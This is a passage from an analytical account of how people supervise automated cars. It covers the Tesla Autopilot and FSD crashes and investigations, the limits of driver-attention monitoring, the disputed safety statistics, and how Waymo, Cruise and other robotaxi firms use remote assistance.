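More than six years after the report, neither NHTSA nor Arizona had satisfied the recommendations addressed to it. NHTSA had already invited companies to publish voluntary safety reports, but by late 2019 only 16 had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California. Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator, said that some of these reports "read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019).

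NHTSA (2020) replied that developers did not yet agree on how to judge such reports, and that a voluntary system was the quickest way to make testing safer and more open. This is a fair point about software, since nobody had a standard measure of how well a car recognises pedestrians. It is much less convincing about operators, because a regulator needs no such measure to ask whether a company uses a second person, bans phones and checks its videos.

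Congress and the Trump administration took up broader rules in 2026. In February a House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set safety standards and override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The draft relied on "safety cases", in which companies explain why their vehicles are safe. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected in Smart Cities Dive that companies would not have to submit them routinely to regulators, the same weakness the NTSB had found in the voluntary reports. By July the administration was also working on requirements for autonomous vehicles' behavior on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

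## Tesla Autopilot, 2016–2026: customers as monitors

Tesla asks its customers for vigilance similar to that of Uber's test drivers, whom Uber trained, gave set routes and recorded on video. Tesla's Autopilot system, released in 2015, steers and controls the speed while the owner watches the road. By the end of 2023, more than two million cars in the United States had it. Their owners learned to monitor it by reading the manual and the car's screen, and by using a system that usually worked.

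### Why the driver can never stop watching

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows the car behind other vehicles, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. With both on, the car is at Level 2, and the driver must watch the road constantly.

Unlike a Level 3 system, a Level 2 system doesn't have to alert the driver to take over, and often couldn't, because software can't warn of a lorry it hasn't detected. The driver therefore has to watch for hazards as carefully as when driving by hand, with almost nothing else to do.

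### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was doing 74 mph on a highway near Williston, Florida, when a truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the 40-year-old driver.

The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds before the crash, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). That was more than enough time for the Tesla driver to stop. At 74 mph, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.8 g needs about 500 feet, a distance the car covered in 4.6 seconds. But he neither braked nor steered. His last recorded action was to raise the cruise-control speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. Investigators never established what he was doing. They found no evidence that he was using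 his phone or laptops, but the phone and one laptop were too damaged for a conclusive examination.

The car did not detect the truck either. Tesla had designed its collision warning and automatic braking to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, not vehicles crossing it. None of the manufacturers that NHTSA questioned had designed automatic braking for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. NHTSA found no defect and closed its first investigation of the system.

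The owner's manual said that Autosteer was only for roads with entry and exit ramps, where no truck should turn across the traffic. The highway at Williston was not such a road. Tesla's software could tell what kind of road the car was on, but it still let the driver switch Autopilot on and would have allowed speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB asked manufacturers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla did not. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how another Tesla drove under a crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 and lost its roof, as the car at Williston had.

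### Mountain View, 2018

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X crashed in Mountain View, California, after Autopilot steered it out of its lane. The driver, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was commuting on a motorway where an exit lane splits off to the left. A widening wedge of pavement, called a gore, separates the exit from the through lanes and ends at a concrete barrier.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), Autosteer turned the car left into the gore 5.9 seconds before impact. Two seconds later the system no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated from 62 mph towards the set speed of 75. The car gave no warning, and neither it nor the driver braked before it hit the barrier's crash cushion at 71 mph.

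A strategy game was running on the driver's phone. The phone's logs do not show whether he was holding it, but they show that on each of the four previous mornings the game was active while he was driving to work with Autopilot on.

He also knew about the fault. Four days earlier he had texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again". The car's data show two similar swerves, on 27 February and 19 March, and both times he had his hands on the wheel and steered back within two seconds. If he had reacted as quickly on 23 March, he would have had nearly four seconds to spare. Manufacturers often rely on telling drivers about a system's limits, but this driver stopped watching the road at a place he passed several times a week, even though he had discovered the fault there himself.

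The NTSB listed Autopilot's steering first in the probable cause, followed by the driver's distraction and his overreliance on the system. Three months earlier, it had named only the operator's failure as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It also found that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if California had repaired the crash cushion. Another car had crushed the cushion 11 days earlier at more than 75 mph, and its driver survived.

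### How a car checks that someone is watching

Both cars gauged the driver's attention by measuring torque, the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. The Williston driver's car detected torque for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of Autopilot use, or about 1% of the time. It displayed seven requests to hold the wheel and sounded six chimes. Each time, he responded before the next, louder chime, so the warning sequence could start over.

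At Mountain View, the car detected torque on the steering wheel for about two-thirds of the time that Autopilot was active. The driver had probably been playing a game, yet by this measure he was far more attentive than the driver at Williston. A hand on the wheel shows little about where the driver is looking. The sensor can also miss hands that are resting lightly on the wheel, because they may produce no torque.

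The warnings came slowly as well. With the Mountain View car's software, a driver following another vehicle on a motorway could go three minutes without touching the wheel before a message appeared. At 70 mph, that is 3.5 miles. A chime sounded 15 seconds after the message and another 10 seconds later, and after five more seconds the car would begin to stop in its lane. United Nations rules used in Europe required the first warning within 15 seconds. Even a warning at 15 seconds would have come too late at Mountain View, because the car last detected the driver's hands about six seconds before the crash.

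After the Williston crash, Tesla began disabling Autosteer for drivers who triggered three audible warnings within an hour, until they switched the car off and on again. This made it harder to keep silencing the alerts with a tug on the wheel, but a driver who touched the wheel regularly would never reach the limit.

A camera facing the driver can detect a glance at a phone within seconds. Tesla began using one to monitor attention in 2021, and later let drivers using its more advanced system take their hands off the wheel as long as the camera showed they were watching the road. Darkness, sunglasses or an obstruction can stop some cameras from monitoring the driver. A camera also shows only where the driver is looking, and a driver can look straight at a hazard without realising that they need to act.

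### Looking at an obstacle and hitting it

In a study published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo put 106 drivers on a test track in cars with highly reliable automation that needed supervision. After 30 minutes, a vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a bag of rubbish, which the automation did not respond to. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. Explaining the system's limits beforehand did not prevent these crashes.

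Victor's group concluded that these drivers had seen the object but expected the car to deal with it. Being on a test track may have encouraged that belief, since few people expect researchers to let them come to harm. With only 76 drivers in the study, the true proportion of such drivers could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. Even 19% would be a serious problem for any safeguard that checks only whether drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road.

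In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments on how long people need to take over and found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to respond to a request or hazard. At 70 mph, a car travels about 280 feet in that time. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet or doing another task that required looking away, and responded faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover. Where the average was longer, individual drivers also varied more, so designers who plan for the average will leave many people too little time.

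These figures apply best to Level 3 cars. A Level 2 car may not issue a takeover request, and the driver can begin to respond only after noticing the problem. Drivers can also respond quickly but do the wrong thing.

Automation doesn't always make drivers less aware. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, point to experiments in which automated driving improved drivers' awareness of the traffic when they had a reason to stay attentive. They had more attention to spare because they didn't have to steer. Tesla's customers can benefit in the same way, but nothing in the car ensures that they direct that attention to the road.

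### 956 crashes and a recall

In 2021 NHTSA opened a new investigation after several Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. The agency eventually reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside 489, mostly because the evidence was insufficient, another driver was at fault, or Autopilot was off or unrelated to the crash.

Of the remaining 467 crashes, 211 were frontal collisions with something in the car's path, 145 were skids on slippery roads, and 111 happened after the driver accidentally cancelled Autosteer. Thirteen of the crashes killed a total of 14 people, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024).

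According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in 109 of the frontal collisions.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

So in more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react, nearly twice the average takeover time in the experiments. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with suitable data, the driver did not brake at all or braked only in the last second. A fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023 closely resembled the one in Williston. A Tesla at highway speed hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer that an attentive driver could have seen in time.

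The drivers who crashed had often met Tesla's requirements for attention. Crash data alone cannot show how often drivers fail, because it leaves out everyone who looked up and braked. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a permissive system. The agency objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that the name misled buyers.

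After two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars in December 2023. The remedy was a software update that enlarged the warnings on some models and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight. The update also suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the cars had the update by the end of 2025.

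When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened another into the recall itself, because updated cars were still crashing. Part of the remedy was optional, and drivers could reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that in tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency was "unable to identify a difference" in when the warnings began before and after the update. A driver could therefore avoid any improvement that depended on the camera by covering it.

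### "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)"

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can also turn at junctions, respond to traffic lights and drive through cities. Despite its name, it is still a Level 2 system.

From 2021 Tesla dropped radar and relied on cameras alone. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating crashes in glare, fog and dust, and by March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system either did not detect that its cameras' view was degraded or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that an update it had since developed might have affected three of the nine crashes.

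A driver has little chance of spotting this kind of failure, because someone squinting into the sun cannot tell whether glare is also affecting the cameras or how well the software is handling it. In a July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they needed to step in. The agency also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". By then the investigation covered 3.2 million cars and had reached the stage NHTSA must complete before seeking a recall, according to Chakraborty's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (2026).

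Another investigation concerns hazards that the car creates. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries, in which cars ran red lights, entered oncoming lanes or broke other traffic laws. Some cars stopped at a red light, then drove off before it changed. Several did so at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since corrected the problem.

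At Williston, an attentive driver could have seen the truck coming. But when a car is waiting properly at a red light, the driver supervising it sees nothing wrong until it moves, and may then have about a second to brake. NHTSA is therefore examining whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. The Fitts group had asked for monitors who understood the situation before an emergency, but a driver can understand the junction perfectly and still not know what the software will do next.

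In March 2026, Electrek counted a third federal inquiry, into how Tesla reports crashes. In June, NHTSA began examining a crash in Texas in which a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. The driver had told deputies he was using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026).

*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October that Tesla's data show driver assistance was engaged when one of its cars crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more such crashes in federal records. The system did not necessarily cause a crash just because it was engaged, and the public versions of these records are too heavily redacted for outsiders to judge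 whether it did.

### One-third of the blame

Tesla settled many lawsuits over Autopilot before trial, but the case of Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, reached a federal jury in Miami. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

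Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let him use Autopilot on a road it was not designed for and had led drivers to trust the system too much. In August 2025 the jury assigned McGee 67% of the fault and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company alone.

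Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied Florida's legal limit. If the limit is three times Tesla's share of the compensation, the company's total would fall from $243 million to about $172 million.

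The percentages are rough judgements, but dividing the fault fits the evidence better than the Tempe prosecution did. McGee knew he had to watch the road, and Tesla had known since at least the NTSB's 2017 report that customers used Autopilot on unsuitable roads and stopped paying attention. One-third seems a reasonable share, perhaps a low one, for a company that could have restricted the system with software.

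### Is supervised driving safer?

Tesla responds that its cars crash less often when the system is on. Its chief financial officer reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Elon Musk used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes. In a June 2026 letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected that Tesla compares its new cars with the whole American fleet, compares different kinds of crash and relies on incomplete data.

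The data are incomplete partly because Tesla learns of most crashes from its cars. NHTSA found that the company largely receives data only when an airbag or similar device fires, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve airbags. A damaged antenna or poor mobile coverage can also keep a severe crash out of the figures. The airbag threshold would badly distort a comparison with all police-reported crashes, but it would not matter if Tesla compared its count with other drivers' airbag crashes.

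The senators also questioned a cut-off under which a crash does not count against FSD if it happens more than five seconds after the system disengages. Federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. NHTSA's detailed review of Autopilot crashes included 55 that followed an accidental override. Of these, 43 happened within five seconds, so a similar cut-off could have left out as many as 12.

Road type matters even more. Suppose that drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles on other roads, whether or not they use an assistance system. If 90% of the miles driven with the system are on motorways, compared with 30% of the miles driven without it, drivers will average 1.3 crashes per million miles with the system and 3.1 without it. The system will look 58% safer even though it prevents no crashes.

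Drivers differ too, since people who buy new and expensive cars are not typical in age or driving record. The transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures for road type and driver age. The reported crash rate was 43% lower with Autopilot than in Teslas with only active safety features. After he allowed for motorway driving, the difference shrank to 10%, and after he also allowed for age, the rate with Autopilot was 11% higher. His adjustments show that the system may account for little of the original advantage, but he had to estimate some of the inputs, so they are not good evidence that Autopilot is dangerous.

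In 2017 NHTSA reported that the rate of crashes with airbag deployment had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla added Autosteer. Randy Whitfield, a statistical consultant, later obtained the data and found that mileage was missing for most of the cars and that the crash rate had gone up among those with complete records.

Supervised driving may still be safer than ordinary driving, particularly for people who watch the road. Tesla could help settle the question by releasing crash and mileage data by road type, car age and software version. Even a favourable result would not show that the car could drive safely alone, because it would measure the car and driver together, including the times the driver prevented a crash.

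### Sharing the wheel or trading it

In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, Autopilot and the driver trade control, taking turns steering. When a car and driver share control instead, they usually do so through haptic shared control, in which a motor gently pushes the steering wheel towards the path the computer has calculated. The driver keeps holding the wheel and can follow the push or resist it.

The case for shared steering is that the driver always stays in the loop, feeling the computer's steering through the wheel and keeping in practice. At Mountain View, a driver who was already steering would have felt the wheel pull left and could have held it straight.

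One argument for trading control is that drivers gain little from sharing it. They still have to steer, and de Winter and Dodou found in earlier work that sharing improved performance only slightly over driving by hand. David Abbink and others replied that sharing was meant to help people catch the automation's errors, not to improve their steering. But sharing depends on an attentive driver, and someone who has grown used to the guidance may follow it when it is wrong. Trading can work even when the driver has stopped paying attention. Automatic emergency braking, for example, takes over briefly and can prevent a crash.

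After arguing both sides in front of their students for ten years, De Winter and colleagues reached a compromise. They think trading works better in simple surroundings and sharing in moderately complex ones. On that view, a system that takes over completely suits a quiet motorway but not a highway with crossing traffic, like the one at Williston. But trading also requires a car that can drive there unsupervised for a while, as at Level 3. A Level 2 system takes over the steering but still depends on drivers to correct it instantly. Tesla's Cybercab, which entered service in September 2026, has no steering wheel or pedals, and its passengers do not supervise it.

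Manufacturers can improve Level 2 systems before the wider argument about them is settled. When NHTSA tested Autopilot, the wheel resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and if they pushed harder, Autosteer switched off. The cruise control could stay on, so some drivers believed the car was still steering as it drifted out of its lane at speed. The A300 at Nagoya had a similar flaw, because its autopilot let the pilot move one control surface while it continued to control the other. The other Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically, so people could take part in the driving without cancelling the assistance.

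## Robotaxis, 2023–2026: remote staff who advise driverless cars

Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot must watch the road because it may need correcting at any moment, but passengers in a robotaxi, a taxi with no driver, do not have to. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading American fleet. Its cars operate at Level 4, so they must be able to reach a safe stop by themselves if something goes wrong. Waymo still employs people to help the cars, but they work in offices that may be thousands of miles away and respond only when a car sends a request.

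### How a car gets help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff did. Interiano (2026) replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can only give a truck information or advice, much as a dispatcher does for a human driver. This is called remote assistance, as distinct from teleoperation, in which a remote person steers the vehicle.

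Waymo described its procedure in its letter to Markey. If, for example, a parked lorry half blocks a street, the car slows or stops and sends a request with video from its cameras. Software passes the request to an available agent qualified to handle that type of question, who answers it or suggests a path around the lorry. The car checks the advice against what its sensors detect, and can follow it, delay or refuse. In one example Waymo published, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. After handling a request, the agent returns to a pool and takes the next one, probably from a different car.

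The exchange takes seconds on average. The car does all the driving throughout, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. An agent is therefore in the loop, in the strict sense, only when the car waits for a reply. Other companies divide the work a little differently. At May Mobility, staff approve manoeuvres that a vehicle proposes when these fall outside its normal behaviour. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, staff also monitor the fleet between requests.

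Tesla's remote staff can drive the car as well as advise it. In its letter, Tesla describes this as a last resort for a car stuck in a bad place, which would otherwise have to wait for someone to come and move it. An employee can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The low limit makes sense because delayed video makes steering difficult, as operators of remote arms found in the 1960s. At 10 mph, a car travels 4.4 feet in 300 milliseconds, a delay that some research suggests is enough to make remote driving dangerous.

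Waymo has built a tool that lets a remote agent move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. This is close to teleoperation, but Waymo says it has never used remote driving, and as of February 2026 staff had used the tool only in training.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines. An American team handles the most difficult jobs, such as dealing with collisions and the police.

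Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* took the ratio of agents to cars as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. It contrasted Waymo with China, where regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars but have since relaxed the rule.

The ratio proves less than that, because it doesn't show how often the cars ask for help. If an agent spends 30 seconds on each request, seventy agents can answer 8,400 requests an hour. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, or a combined 24,000 miles each hour, so the team could answer one request for roughly every three miles driven. In 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, said that its cars started a remote assistance session every four to five miles. Seventy agents could therefore serve Waymo's cars even if they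 needed more help than Cruise's did. Waymo's cars probably need much less, since the team must keep people in reserve for busy periods, but only the number of requests could confirm this. All seven companies refused to give Markey that number.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office that drew on answers from seven companies, criticised Waymo for being the only one to use staff overseas. The median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American centres and 250 for those abroad. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds. May Mobility's delay was usually 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. Motional's was 300 milliseconds from the car to the agent and 80 in the other direction. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures.

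Markey's office is right that nobody has established how much delay is safe for remote assistance. But the overseas centres do not seem to add much delay. Sending the video and returning the answer takes about 0.5 seconds with an agent in the Philippines and 0.3 seconds with one in America, while the agent may need several seconds to look and decide. The 0.2-second difference would matter much more if the agent were steering the car.

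The report's complaint about driving licences is stronger. Waymo's agents in the Philippines need a Philippine licence but not an American one, so they have not had to pass an American test on the rules of the road. Waymo trains them on local road rules and makes all agents recertify every six months, but outsiders cannot compare its training with a state driving test.

### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

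In Texas, as in other American states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, because children may be about to cross. At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened next.

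An empty Waymo approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars in the next lane then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car went by on its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and none hit anyone.

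Companies normally keep people involved to correct the machine. In Austin, the car had stopped correctly, but a person's mistake set it moving again.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office thought this incident cast doubt on that claim. The car can reject advice that its sensors contradict, as it did with the cyclist. But it presumably requested advice about the bus because its software could not determine whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Such a safeguard is therefore least effective when the software cannot resolve a question itself, which is when the car most needs a person.

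Markey's office also asked whether a slow connection or the lack of an American licence had played a part. Neither looks likely, because the agent was in Michigan and the agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the signals were off, but these are guesses.

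Waymo could make such a mistake less likely by requiring a second agent to confirm every "no", since a wrong "no" could kill a child and a wrong "yes" only makes the car wait briefly. If each agent is wrong once in 100 times and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in 10,000. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because both agents would be looking at the same video.

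### A recall, and more incidents after it

Waymo had recalled its cars a month earlier over how they behaved around school buses. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta and stopped at a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side while children were getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation in October, titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

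Waymo gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

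Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 violations that autumn, about 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. In a letter of 5 November, Waymo assured the district that it had updated the software, though the update had only begun to reach the cars that day. Five of the 19 violations came after the letter. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January.

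On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a second investigation, a "recall query" into 2,895 cars, to determine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency has kept the total confidential.

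Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The company also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation. Austin's buses have cameras to record violations, while the reports from Atlanta depended on witnesses.

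The November correction may have worked despite the later incidents. It stopped cars from driving on to make way for a bus, but it could not stop an agent from giving a wrong answer, as happened in January. NHTSA has not said publicly how many of the later incidents involved an agent. If many did, Waymo will need to change its questions, its video or its training as well as its driving software.

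### Cruise, October 2023

A driverless car can also do harm by moving before anyone has looked at the situation. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over to the kerb, a standard way for a Level 4 car to reach a safe state. The woman was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

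By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Staff met several regulators that day and played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection interrupted it. They did not mention the dragging aloud, and the company's written report to NHTSA left it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

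Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It did not find that employees had intended to deceive anyone. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, and in November 2024 it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month. The regulators had relied on Cruise's account of its own vehicle, as the FAA had relied on Boeing's. California could act as it did only because Cruise operated under permits that the state could suspend.

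Waymo handled a collision differently on 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, California, where one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out from between stopped vehicles near a school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how the car braked from 17 mph and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. The girl, who had minor injuries, had walked to the side of the road.

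It is much safer to leave the car in place until someone has checked around and beneath it, even if it blocks traffic. But Waymo's letter to Markey describes cars designed to pull over after a collision whether or not a person has confirmed it. The Santa Monica incident does not show what a Waymo would do if its sensors missed someone underneath.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars stalled at junctions and added to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

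The cars were designed to treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes sent an agent a request for confirmation first, and so many requests arrived together that some cars had to wait. Waymo said it had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

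A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a queue builds up. A team of 70 agents, each spending 30 seconds on a request, can answer 140 requests a minute. On a normal day, 3,000 cars each send one request every 50 minutes, or 60 a minute in total, which keeps 30 agents busy. Then the power fails in a city with 1,000 of the cars. Each one reaches an unlit signal after two minutes of driving and waits there for confirmation.

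To keep those cars moving, the team would have to give them 500 answers a minute. The 2,000 cars in other cities still need 40 answers a minute, and if agents deal with those first, only 100 are left for the city without power. Each of the 1,000 cars there then gets one answer every ten minutes. It drives for two of those minutes and stands at a junction for the other eight, so about 800 cars are standing still at any moment.

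Preventing this with more staff would require 270 agents, almost four times the normal team. If the cars requested help at only one unlit signal in ten, they would initially send fewer than 50 requests a minute, which the existing team could handle. Changing the software is cheaper than hiring, but the cars would make more decisions without human advice.

The team in the example is more than twice the size needed on a normal day, when cars run into trouble at different times. A power cut, flood or earthquake causes trouble for all of them at once, so a company can't judge from its average workload whether it has enough staff. A larger fleet in one city raises the peak workload further. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars, according to a headline in Claims Journal.

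### Lessons from military drones

Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot, did some of the early research on supervising drones from a distance. She sat beside drone operators in small trailers, looking for ways to improve their work. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* summarises five problems she thinks robotaxi companies are repeating.

One problem is delay. Cummings describes a Waymo agent who told a car to turn left when the traffic light looked yellow in the video but had already turned red. She thinks Waymo should base its agents closer than the Philippines. Moving them would shorten the exchange by about 0.2 seconds, and a light would rarely change in that time. Waymo would reduce the risk more by keeping agents from advising on anything that can change within a few seconds, or by having the car check the light again before it moves.

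Confusing controls caused many drone crashes. In one case, operators who meant to launch a missile shut down the engine instead. Some companies now use video game controllers to drive automated shuttle buses. Cummings says this can lead to mode confusion, which she considers a factor in a recent crash in Orlando. The risk of confusing controls applies most directly to companies whose staff can move the vehicle themselves.

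Drone crews were bored for long periods and then had too much to do in an emergency. Agents in Waymo's pool avoid part of this problem because they answer questions instead of watching one quiet car for hours, but they can still face a sudden rush, as happened in San Francisco. Answering hundreds of easy questions may also make them careless about the rare difficult one, though nobody outside the companies has the data to test this.

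The armed forces also rewrote their training once they understood which skills remote operators needed, whereas no federal rule sets qualifications for robotaxi staff. They planned for lost connections too, so some drones can fly to a safe area or land by themselves. Robotaxi companies say their cars can pull over without help. Stopping is a good plan when one car loses its connection, but hundreds of cars stopping at once can block a city's streets, including for fire engines.

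### Do driverless cars crash less?

Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites the company's figures of 80% fewer crashes with any injury and 92% fewer accidents involving pedestrians.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million miles of driverless travel and found nine claims for property damage and two for injury. They calculated that human drivers would have caused about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance. Waymo helped to write this study too, but claims are harder to overlook than crashes that nobody reports to the police.

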